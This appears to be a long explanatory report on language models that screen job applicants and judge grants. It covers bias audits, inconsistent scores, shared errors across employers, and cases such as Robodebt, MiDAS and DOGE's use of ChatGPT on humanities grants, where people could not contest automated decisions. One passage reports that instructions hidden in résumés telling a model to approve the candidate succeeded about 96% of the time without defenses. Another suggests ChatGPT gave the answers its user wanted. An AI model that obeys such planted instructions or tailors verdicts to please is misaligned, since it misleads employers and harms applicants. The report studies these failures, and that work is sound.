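# Consent and recourse when language models evaluate people and organizations

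## How language models come to evaluate people and organizations

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to a written request. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models. The request can include almost any document or question, so the same program that drafts an email can also grade an essay, score a job applicant out of 100 or give an opinion on a local builder. Employers, research funders, teachers and reviewers of scientific papers use language models this way, and the person or firm being evaluated may never find out.

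Consent here covers what people should know before a model evaluates them and whether they can refuse, and recourse covers what they can do if the evaluation is wrong.

### One evaluation, step by step

Hiring is the best-documented case. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models as résumé screeners for fourteen jobs, including backend software engineer, and described how a complete screening system fits together. A backend engineer builds the parts of a website that visitors never see.

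The process starts with data about the applicant, usually a résumé that software converts to plain text. British employers also use automated tools to score written interview answers, transcripts of video interviews and performance in behavior games, according to *Key findings* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

Next, somebody has to tell the model what to look for. The instruction, or prompt, may be a single line in ChatGPT, or it may include a rubric, which lists criteria and describes what counts as meeting each one. For the engineer's job, Roy and colleagues required backend experience and three skills, including SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Recruiters can also use a model to help write the criteria before using one to evaluate applicants. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed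 22 American recruiters in late 2025. One director of recruitment described having Gemini transcribe the conversation with the hiring manager and pick out its themes, then using AI to draft the interview questions and rubrics, and added, "We don't have to do too much beyond that."

The model then returns its judgment in a form that somebody has chosen, and that choice can affect whether an applicant is rejected. Roy and colleagues compared six forms: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. One of the models, MiniMax-M3, gave the engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 when the researchers deleted three required skills. When asked only to shortlist or reject, the same model shortlisted both versions every time. An employer that used the scores with a pass mark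 of 60 would therefore, on average, have rejected a résumé that the same model always shortlisted.

Someone then acts on the model's output. Recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues insisted that they made the decisions, but several described deferring to the output. One called the percentage match that ChatGPT produces "a helpful tip". Another said they could "almost blindly" send candidates to interview if they were among the 15% an AI agent had approved. A third saw no need to double-check the candidates the filter had removed. Twenty-two interviews cannot establish how common this is, though recruiters have little reason to invent such habits.

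The last step is recording the evaluation. In the design by Roy and colleagues, the system keeps the model's output, any reasons it gave, the rules in force and any exception a manager authorized, so that a later reader can tell whether an applicant had a skill or someone waived the requirement. Ordinary record-keeping is less thorough. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues about putting AI summaries of interviews in the candidate's file for the hiring manager. The full transcript exists, but "it's very uncommon" for anyone to check it. If a recruiter types a question into a chatbot and notes down only the number it returns, the company may have nothing to show an applicant who later asks what happened.

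### Who knows about whom

Three parties take part in an evaluation. The subject is the person or organization being evaluated. The evaluator is whoever runs the model, often a vendor of screening software. The decision-maker is whoever relies on the result, such as an employer, a lender, an editor or a funder. One company can be both evaluator and decision-maker, as when its recruiter pastes résumés into a chatbot. The model's developer is less directly involved. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many organizations screen with general-purpose models that they have not adapted to the task, and the developer of such a model may not know that organizations use it this way.

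People being evaluated often know that software is involved but little else. The ICO found that candidates could usually tell that an automated tool was being used, because it was an obvious part of the process. But employers' privacy notices often described the tools only in general terms or pointed to another company's policy. When a recruiter runs a résumé through a chatbot without telling the applicant, the applicant has no sign that software was used.

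Decision-makers can also misunderstand their own procedures. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's summary of the same report, concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that many of them believed they were not. The evidence came from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk, and volunteers are unlikely to be the least careful employers.

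Some scientific peer reviewers report using language models in ways their conference forbids. ICML, a large machine learning conference, received 24,661 papers in 2026 and placed reviewers under one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them only for understanding papers and polishing the reviewer's own text. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed participants anonymously afterwards. Among reviewers who responded, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Not all of this was evaluation, since polishing text was the most common use overall, but an organizer reading one of those reviews had no sure way to tell whether its judgments came from the reviewer or a model.

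A vendor that scores an applicant's résumé may never learn that the employer rejected the applicant. A rejected applicant seeking recourse can then face an employer who cannot explain the score and a vendor who did not make the decision.

### Scores, standing profiles and chatbot answers

Much evaluation of researchers, like the engineer's score, is done for a single decision. Science|Business, a news outlet on research policy, reports that Spain's La Caixa Foundation used a specially trained model to screen out about one in six applications to one of its biomedical funding calls. Two human reviewers checked whether the rejections were fair. An everyday example for writing is a teacher who has a model mark an essay.

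Language models also help evaluate organizations. Companies and universities commonly apply for money from ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds biomedical research. ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* tells applicants to one program that language models will "organize, summarize, and surface key information" from their submissions and that human experts will make every decision. The model influences what the experts notice, much as an AI summary of an interview influences a hiring manager, even though it doesn't score the submissions.

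A vendor compiles a standing profile about a person or firm and supplies it to many buyers, who each use it to make their own decisions. In a lawsuit reported by HR Dive, job applicants allege that the recruitment software company Eightfold AI built such profiles without their knowledge. Unlike an error in a score for one vacancy, an error in a standing profile can hurt an applicant's chances with one employer after another, and none of them has much reason to look for it.

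Anyone can also ask a chatbot about a named person or firm. A purchasing manager might ask whether a supplier pays its debts, or a voter might ask what a mayor has been accused of. In these cases, the chatbot's operator is the evaluator and the person asking is the decision-maker. The model writes a new answer each time, from its training and perhaps from a web search, so two people may get different accounts of the same mayor, and there may be no stored file for the mayor to correct. No one tells the mayor about these answers either. A casual answer can also become evidence for a hiring decision, as when a recruiter asks a chatbot about a candidate by name.

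### How common the practice is

Estimates of the share of employers that use AI in hiring range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted. SHRM, the American professional body for human resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and reported in *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting. That figure includes scheduling interviews and placing job ads, so fewer than 27% had AI evaluate applicants. But 60% of the largest organizations used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of small ones, and large employers receive many applications. The share of applicants who encounter an AI tool is therefore probably higher than the share of employers that use one.

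At the other extreme, Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing tools, found that 87% of the American hiring managers in its survey used AI in at least one part of recruitment. The most common use was résumé screening, at 58%. Some of the gap with SHRM arises because SHRM counted what organizations had adopted, while Resume Genius counted anything an individual does. Commercial interest may also account for some of it. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) asked 1,725 people in a hiring experiment how often they used AI for HR purposes. About 36% said weekly or daily, and another 37% said monthly or less. Occasional use is therefore widespread, but only a minority use AI regularly, which makes both survey results believable.

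Official figures for AI use across all businesses are lower. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed a US Census Bureau survey and found that 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Marketing was the most common function. The survey received some 117,000 responses, a response rate of only about 10%.

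People who already have jobs are evaluated by software more often, but much of that software contains no language model. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, asked managers about tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of managers reported that their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan.

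An international survey by the OECD found that about a third of teachers used AI for work in 2024, and a quarter of those used it to assess or mark students. That is roughly one teacher in twelve, and the share has probably risen since. Gallup found that 58% of American teachers receive no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. In scientific peer review, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 21% of the official reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, from start to finish. The estimate comes from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text. Such software can mistake a human review that a model has polished for one written entirely by a model.

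None of these surveys covers chatbot answers about named people and companies. These questions may come from a neighbor or a journalist rather than an employer or school.

### How a model differs from a formula

Institutions scored people long before language models existed. A traditional credit score, for example, combines a fixed list of facts with fixed weights. The same facts give the same score, and anyone with the formula can work out which fact lowered the score most. The ICO found that many job applications start with an even simpler filter, yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK. The regulator does not treat the result as a decision, because the software applies a static rule and weighs nothing.

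A language model takes in free text, so it can recognize when two applicants have described the same experience in different words, which a formula cannot do. It may also respond to things nobody meant it to consider, such as an instruction in a résumé to approve the candidate. Roy and colleagues found that such instructions succeeded about 96% of the time without protective measures and less than 6% of the time with good ones.

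A model will also write out reasons on request, but these are further output from the same program, and Roy and colleagues found that they often failed to match the decision. Identical requests can also produce different answers, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero, so the researchers submitted each résumé to each model 20 times at that setting. An applicant's score may therefore be only one of several that the model could have given the same résumé.

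Organizations also use language models to evaluate people because it costs less. The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. At five minutes each, a person would need more than 800 hours to read them all. A model can process a résumé for a few cents or less, so an evaluator has little reason to limit itself to people who applied, or to evaluate them only once. Promises of human review are still expensive to keep, because half an hour of a competent person's time costs many times as much as the original evaluation.

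### The safeguards

Notice means telling the subject that an evaluation will happen or has happened, and how it was used. ARPA-H gave advance notice in its statement to applicants.

Consent is the subject's agreement to the evaluation, given with enough information and a real option to refuse. ICML offered authors something close to this by letting them require that reviewers of their paper use no language model, if they accepted the same restriction when reviewing. Kim and colleagues report that authors chose this for 29.4% of main-track papers. Enough reviewers broke the ban that some of these papers were reviewed with a language model anyway.

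The remaining safeguards apply once an evaluation exists, and together they make up recourse. An explanation states why the evaluation came out as it did, in enough detail for the subject to check it. Correction means changing a wrong fact or unsupported conclusion in the evaluator's record and in the copies that others hold. Human review means that a person with the information and authority to change the result considers the case again. A recruiter who forwards an AI summary without reading it has not reviewed the case. Compensation is money or another remedy for harm that a wrong evaluation caused.

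Computer scientists use the phrase "algorithmic recourse" more narrowly, to mean the changes a subject could make to get a better result from the same model. For example, an engineer who scores badly for lack of SQL could take a course in it. But if the engineer already knows SQL and the model overlooked it in the résumé, the engineer needs contestation, the chance to argue that the evaluation was wrong.

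## Accuracy, bias and repeatability of model scores of job applicants

A model's score of a job applicant can be wrong in four ways. The model may get a fact wrong, such as whether the applicant knows SQL. The score may measure something that has little to do with doing the job well. It may be lower for one race or sex than for another. Or it may change when the employer submits the same résumé again. An applicant who wants to contest a rejection needs to know which of these happened, but can't tell from the rejection email because it looks the same in every case.

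### Race and gender

Most research on résumé screening by language models has looked for bias. The usual method, taken from field experiments on human employers, is to send two applications that are identical except for the name and record which one gets a callback. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real American ads for entry-level jobs, the study created four pairs of candidates, each pairing a distinctively white name with a distinctively Black one. Each model was given one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a phone screen, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model.

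GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the fourteen models, answered yes to applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than to those with Black names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favored women, in one case by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender.

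Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then improved. That may be right, but the audit didn't examine how developers trained the models, and its evidence about older models comes from GPT-3.5 alone. Castleman and colleagues found a similar reversal with a different design. When they forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, white men tended to come last, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference.

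An average gap is also a poor measure of how often a name changed the result. GPT-3.5 gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs (5.8%), favoring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that favored Black names overall, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, and its average gap implies that it favored the white name in roughly 1,460 of them. Every later model gave different answers in at least 547 pairs, including the four with no clear average gap. An applicant can therefore lose an interview because of their name even when the model treats the two groups equally on average.

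Roy and colleagues found the same pattern with Indian surnames. They found no overall difference in scores between surnames associated with protected castes and tribes and other surnames, but GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened IT résumé at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results and found others where the difference was reversed, so ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

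### Why the audits disagree

A November 2026 audit found that language models estimated higher salaries, on average, for men than for women with the same résumés. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for a woman and one for a man from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of a regular recruiter working under time pressure and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training. Every model's average estimate was higher for men in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

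Studies disagree partly because researchers ask models different questions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) put several questions about 120 résumés to seven older models, including GPT-4 and three versions of LLaMA 2. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely than men to get the job, and the models generally rated them as better qualified. But five of the seven models offered women less pay on average. The pay gap was small, under three cents on the dollar across all industries combined. An employer that audited only callbacks would conclude that the model favored women, but would usually conclude the reverse if it audited only salary offers.

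The audits also differed in which parts of the résumé they changed. Gao and colleagues changed only the name. Keita and colleagues also changed the honorific, the pronouns and some descriptive wording. For example, the woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they varied the wording separately from the name, honorific and pronouns. The wording associated with men raised all four models' salary estimates in both roles. A male name, honorific and pronouns raised the estimates of three models in the recruiter role but only one in the senior role, and had no detectable effect on GPT-4o-mini's estimates in either role.

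Much of the salary gap therefore came from wording, so an employer that deletes names before screening would leave part of the gap in place. Gerszberg and colleagues found that telling models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion did not consistently reduce bias. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce it either, and it cut the chance of hiring anyone by 15% to 40%.

The salary audits mostly used older models, so their results are weak evidence about a model released in 2026. One of those older models, GPT-3.5, also favored men in the callback audit.

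### Bias among real applicants

Tests that swap applicants' names cannot find bias that enters through other information. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million real applications from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Its software contained no language model and did not use names. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a statistical model compared their play with that of people already in the job.

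Disparate impact is a markedly worse outcome for a protected group under a rule that looks neutral. As a rule of thumb, American regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the pymetrics software passed this test, recommending 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about 11% of the positions with enough data failed for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of applications from Black applicants.

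Failing the test does not prove illegal discrimination, and most applicants had not reported their race. But gaps remained for some positions even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each of its models, and those gaps were not visible in the combined figures. When a vendor publishes one reassuring ratio for all its customers, the figure may be accurate but of little use to an applicant for a particular job.

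An applicant could not detect group bias alone, because it shows up only in selection rates across many people or in thousands of paired tests. An applicant who managed to resubmit a résumé under another name would probably see no change, since even GPT-3.5 gave both names the same answer in 94% of pairs, and a single changed answer might be chance. Employers, vendors and regulators can get the necessary data. People who sue together, as applicants have done in a case against the software company Workday, sometimes can too.

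### Whether scores follow qualifications

Castleman and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better candidate. Real hiring data rarely show who the better candidate was, so they built pairs of résumés in which the answer was known. For each of 186 job ads, they wrote a résumé that met every requirement, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. They then asked nine models to choose the better candidate or declare a tie.

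Five of the nine models chose correctly at least 95% of the time when the candidates differed by three qualifications, but none did when they differed by only one. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a one-qualification difference, at 87% or 93% depending on which model had written the résumés, while GPT-4o-mini managed only 50% or 59%. Newer and larger models generally did better, so this problem may well shrink. But a popular vacancy probably attracts many applicants who differ by only one qualification.

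In most of the mistakes, the model declared a tie when one candidate was better. An employer could send ties to a person, which would do applicants little harm, but it loses that protection if it makes the model pick a winner every time. Models also picked winners when the candidates were equally qualified. When the résumés included signs of race or gender, most models did so more than 10% of the time. Some justified the choice with "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting.

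The test résumés were tidier than real ones. Accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points in a smaller test with anonymized résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit.

### Wrong facts

The checklist test by Roy and colleagues provides the closest evidence on misread facts. All four models reliably detected when the researchers had added a preferred qualification. When the researchers had removed required ones, the models detected it between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the time.

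The models were much better at finding a skill that was there than at noticing that one was missing. They would therefore be more likely to credit a rival with SQL that the rival's résumé never mentions than to overlook SQL on the engineer's résumé. The engineer can still lose the interview because of a rival's false credit, and checking their own record would not reveal the error. The researchers gave the models clean text and did not test the software that converts résumé files to text, which can drop a line before any model reads it.

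Wrong inputs can also affect later applications. Bommasani and colleagues report that pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. An applicant who played badly because a phone rang would have been judged on the same results by every employer they applied to that used the company's software during that period.

Applicants are better placed than anyone to catch a wrong fact about themselves. An engineer whose checklist says "SQL: absent" knows at once whether that is true. But applicants need to see the checklist or the extracted text, because they cannot tell which fact was wrong from a score of 59.5, let alone from a rejection without a score.

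### Whether the score predicts job performance

A model can read every résumé correctly and still apply a useless standard. For example, if an employer requires a degree that makes no difference to the work, the model will reject capable people who don't have one. Castleman and colleagues therefore describe high marks on their test as necessary but not sufficient. Neither they nor Roy and colleagues compared scores with later job performance.

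Pymetrics trained each of its models to tell at least 50 of an employer's current employees from random people in its database. A high score meant that an applicant played the company's games like those employees, who may or may not have been the best people for the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not say how many of the rejections were mistakes.

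Employers find it hard to check how accurate a model's scores are because they see the performance only of people they hired. If the model screens out someone who would have been excellent, no performance review records the mistake. An employer could learn more by hiring a few people regardless of their scores and later comparing their performance with that of other hires, but that costs money and few managers would volunteer for it.

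A rejected applicant has even less evidence for judging the screen. Someone who does well in a similar job elsewhere is only one example, and even a good screen turns down some people who meet the standard it was meant to measure. An applicant can object to the standard itself, if the employer discloses it. About one in eight pymetrics applications was for work as a hand laborer or material mover, and those applicants could reasonably ask why a game about taking risks should matter for that work.

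### Different scores for the same résumé

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit that had commercial chatbots rate résumés repeatedly, found that consistency "varied dramatically" from one model to another. For a finance job, ratings from the fast version of ChatGPT averaged 91.8, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of scores from their average) of 1.5 points.

Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 3.0, and repeated scores of the same résumé have a standard deviation of 0.4. An applicant who would average 3.1 over many runs is a quarter of a standard deviation above the cut-off. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single run puts this applicant below 3.0 about 40% of the time, and someone who averages 2.9 gets an interview just as often.

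The employer could score each résumé 16 times and use the average, which would cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and the first applicant's risk of rejection to about 16%. This would be cheap, at a few cents a run, but it would help only applicants near the cut-off. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the ChatGPT ratings, an applicant whose average was about 0.4 points above the cut-off would have a 40% risk of rejection on a single run, while one five points above it would have almost no risk.

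Averaging does not help when the employer changes something between one applicant and the next. Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés at a time, and all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. An employer can guard against this by running every comparison in both orders.

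Changing the model without changing the pass mark is another risk. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's shortlisted candidates from its rejected ones was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A score of 60 would therefore suggest that the candidate was shortlisted if it came from MiniMax, but rejected if it came from DeepSeek. Even an upgrade within one family of models can shift scores. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), which used several models to judge the same résumés, found that GPT-5.1 gave higher average scores than GPT-5.2.

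Layout and phrasing can also affect scores. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes a test that changes only the presentation of a résumé and counts how often two candidates then swap places. It treats a swap as instability but not automatically as an error, because the new order may be the correct one. That is fair, but the two orders cannot both be right, and an applicant cannot know which one the employer got.

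Applicants could detect variation between runs only by submitting the same application twice and seeing both scores, which employers rarely allow. Running the résumé through ChatGPT several times would show how much ChatGPT's scores vary between runs of the applicant's own prompt, but the employer may use another model and will almost certainly use another prompt. The employer can score the same application twice at any time for almost nothing.

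### The same mistake at many employers

The pymetrics software gave the same game results the same score every time, so it would also have repeated any mistake. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 of its models in use at more than one company. Philosophers and computer scientists call such shared dependence "algorithmic monoculture". According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the most prominent objection to it is the fear that the same people will be shut out everywhere.

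Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each with a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same score and cut-off, they all make the same decision, so the chance is 30%.

Different language models make partly correlated errors when they score job applicants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They rated a subset by hand and treated the gap between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. More accurate models had more similar errors. Whether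 two models had the same developer made little difference in this test.

With a correlation of 0.65, the chance that all ten employers in the illustration falsely reject the applicant is about 5%, assuming errors follow a bell curve and are equally correlated for every pair of employers. That is far closer to the chance with a shared score than to the 6 in a million. The true correlation may be lower, because a mistake in the human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlation could be higher for current ones if better models continue to make more similar mistakes.

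Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the share would have been about 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably people every firm was right to reject, so the 20% is not the false rejection rate.

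The same pattern appears in real applications, but it is weaker. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, the software recommended against 10% every time. If its decisions were independent, that figure would be about 3%, given its average rejection rate of 41.8%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, it recommended against 4% every time, which is also well above chance but amounts to only about 20 people.

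Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics results with a field experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where the rejections looked independent. The comparison is weakened by the experiment's design, which made the résumés equally appealing and so left employers little real difference in quality to agree about. The pymetrics applicants did differ in quality, so some of their repeated rejections may have been correct.

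The researchers also scored 939 applicants with 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But an applicant would have needed to apply to 25 suitable positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Monoculture is less worrying if the number of jobs stays the same, because a shared score then changes who gets the jobs but not how many people work. In another simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, in which each firm had one opening, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favored candidates had several offers to choose from. The firms did worse because they were less likely to hire the people whom the human raters had scored highest. Neither result helps an applicant whom the shared model has misjudged,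 who would have had ten separate chances if the employers had judged independently.

That applicant would also struggle to notice that anything had gone wrong. In the field experiment, about a quarter of applications got a callback. At that rate, ten employers deciding independently would all reject the same person about 6% of the time, so ten rejections in a row are weak evidence of a problem.

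## Cases in which people could not contest an automated assessment

A rejected job applicant may have no reason to suspect an error. In several well-documented cases, though, the subjects knew something was wrong and many objected immediately, but getting the error fixed took a lawsuit, an audit or a newspaper investigation. Four of these cases are from before 2020 and did not involve language models. Two relied on simple arithmetic and two on statistical models. In two more cases, from 2025, US officials used language models to judge grants and contracts.

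### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government program to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in 2023, traced it to a 2015 budget measure. Software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave a yearly total, so the program divided that total evenly across the year, a method called income averaging.

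Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then went back to university and claimed benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the student seems to have failed to report A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. An expert who analyzed the method for the commission wrote in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and for anyone without standard full-time hours.

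The government sent people letters saying that their records did not match and asking them to confirm or correct the figures. Anyone who did not respond, or could not find payslips from years before, could receive a debt calculated from the average. In effect, this put the burden of proof on the people charged, because the government had never established that they owed the money.

Some people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so others with the same kind of debt usually could not learn of them, and the department continued the practice. Public criticism was already heavy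 by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry by the Australian financial regulator APRA. The government kept using averages as its only evidence until November 2019.

That month the Federal Court ruled against the program in a case that a public legal aid service had brought for one woman. The New Daily (2023) reports that by then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. That is an average of about A$2,000 each, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

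A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and canceled debts. The royal commission then heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the program was legal, and victims won a second settlement, which a court approved in June 2026. The second settlement brought the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people are due compensation, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports, and in September 2026 parliament passed a law to keep the payments from counting as income. The company that financed the lawsuit has gone to the appeals court over its own payout, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

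### Michigan's unemployment fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and for nearly two years let it make fraud findings without a person checking them. MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' records. According to the plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, it also spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over all the weeks in that quarter, so people who truthfully reported weeks without pay looked dishonest.

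The agency sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they did not answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud by default. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the finding when the agency took their tax refund, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

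Claimants sued in 2015, the state's auditor general criticized the agency in 2016, and the agency then reviewed its old findings. Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of 40,195 findings that the software made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which a person played some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups of claims may have differed in other ways, but a person's involvement did not make a finding reliable.

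The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that victims could also claim damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to pay $20 million more.

### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance toward childcare. From 2013 to 2019 it used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked those with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International's 2021 report, states that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a factor, and that the staff who checked applications saw the score but no reason for it.

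The model was only one part of the affair. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and treated all their customers as suspects. They read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros, often with no explanation of what they had done wrong. When parents went to court, the tax authority sometimes withheld part of their file.

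The national ombudsman had criticized the tax authority in 2017, and a lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pressing it. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The government promised every victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognized around 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for a decision on larger losses.

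### Teachers' scores in Houston

Houston's public schools rated teachers partly by a score from the software company SAS. A statistical model predicted how much each teacher's students would improve on standardized tests, and the score attributed the difference between predicted and actual improvement to the teacher. Teachers could lose their jobs because of low scores.

Teachers could see their scores but could not check them, because SAS treated its calculations as a trade secret. The district admitted that a data-entry mistake or faulty code could make a score wrong, but it would not recalculate a single teacher's score, because each score depended on everyone else's and a correction could change them all. An employer that has a model rank applicants against each other could use the same excuse to refuse a correction.

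In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court rejected most of the teachers' union's claims but let it go to trial on the claim that firing teachers over scores they could not verify denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The court did not order SAS, the company that calculated the scores, to publish its method, but said the district might have to stop using the scores to dismiss people if it wanted to keep the method secret. Nobody ever established how many of the scores were wrong, and the district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify and paid $237,000 toward the union's legal costs.

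Language models make some parts of contesting an assessment harder. A Robodebt victim could use old payslips to show exactly where the average went wrong, and SAS could at least have rerun its model and obtained the same number. A person who loses out because of a chatbot's answer may get a different answer when they ask the same question again.

### ChatGPT and American humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US government agency that funds scholars, museums and universities. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grantees learned that they had lost grants already awarded to them, worth over $100 million in total. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had chosen which grants to cut. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the federal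 judge who heard the grantees' lawsuits, used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct what the two employees did.

President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox of DOGE then gave ChatGPT a short description, taken from a spreadsheet, of each grant marked "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

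ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of the oldest building in Albany, New York, on the grounds that it celebrated Dutch colonial culture. It also answered yes for a plan to digitize old Boston Pops concerts. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT was giving the reasons it inferred Fox wanted. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the words "relate at all" may be enough to explain the answers.

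DOGE staff sent the grantees a form letter. They wrote that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that the recipient had failed to comply with the grant's terms, but they did not name any failure or mention DEI or ChatGPT. They sent the letters from an address outside the agency, typed in the signature of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, and invited "only urgent questions".

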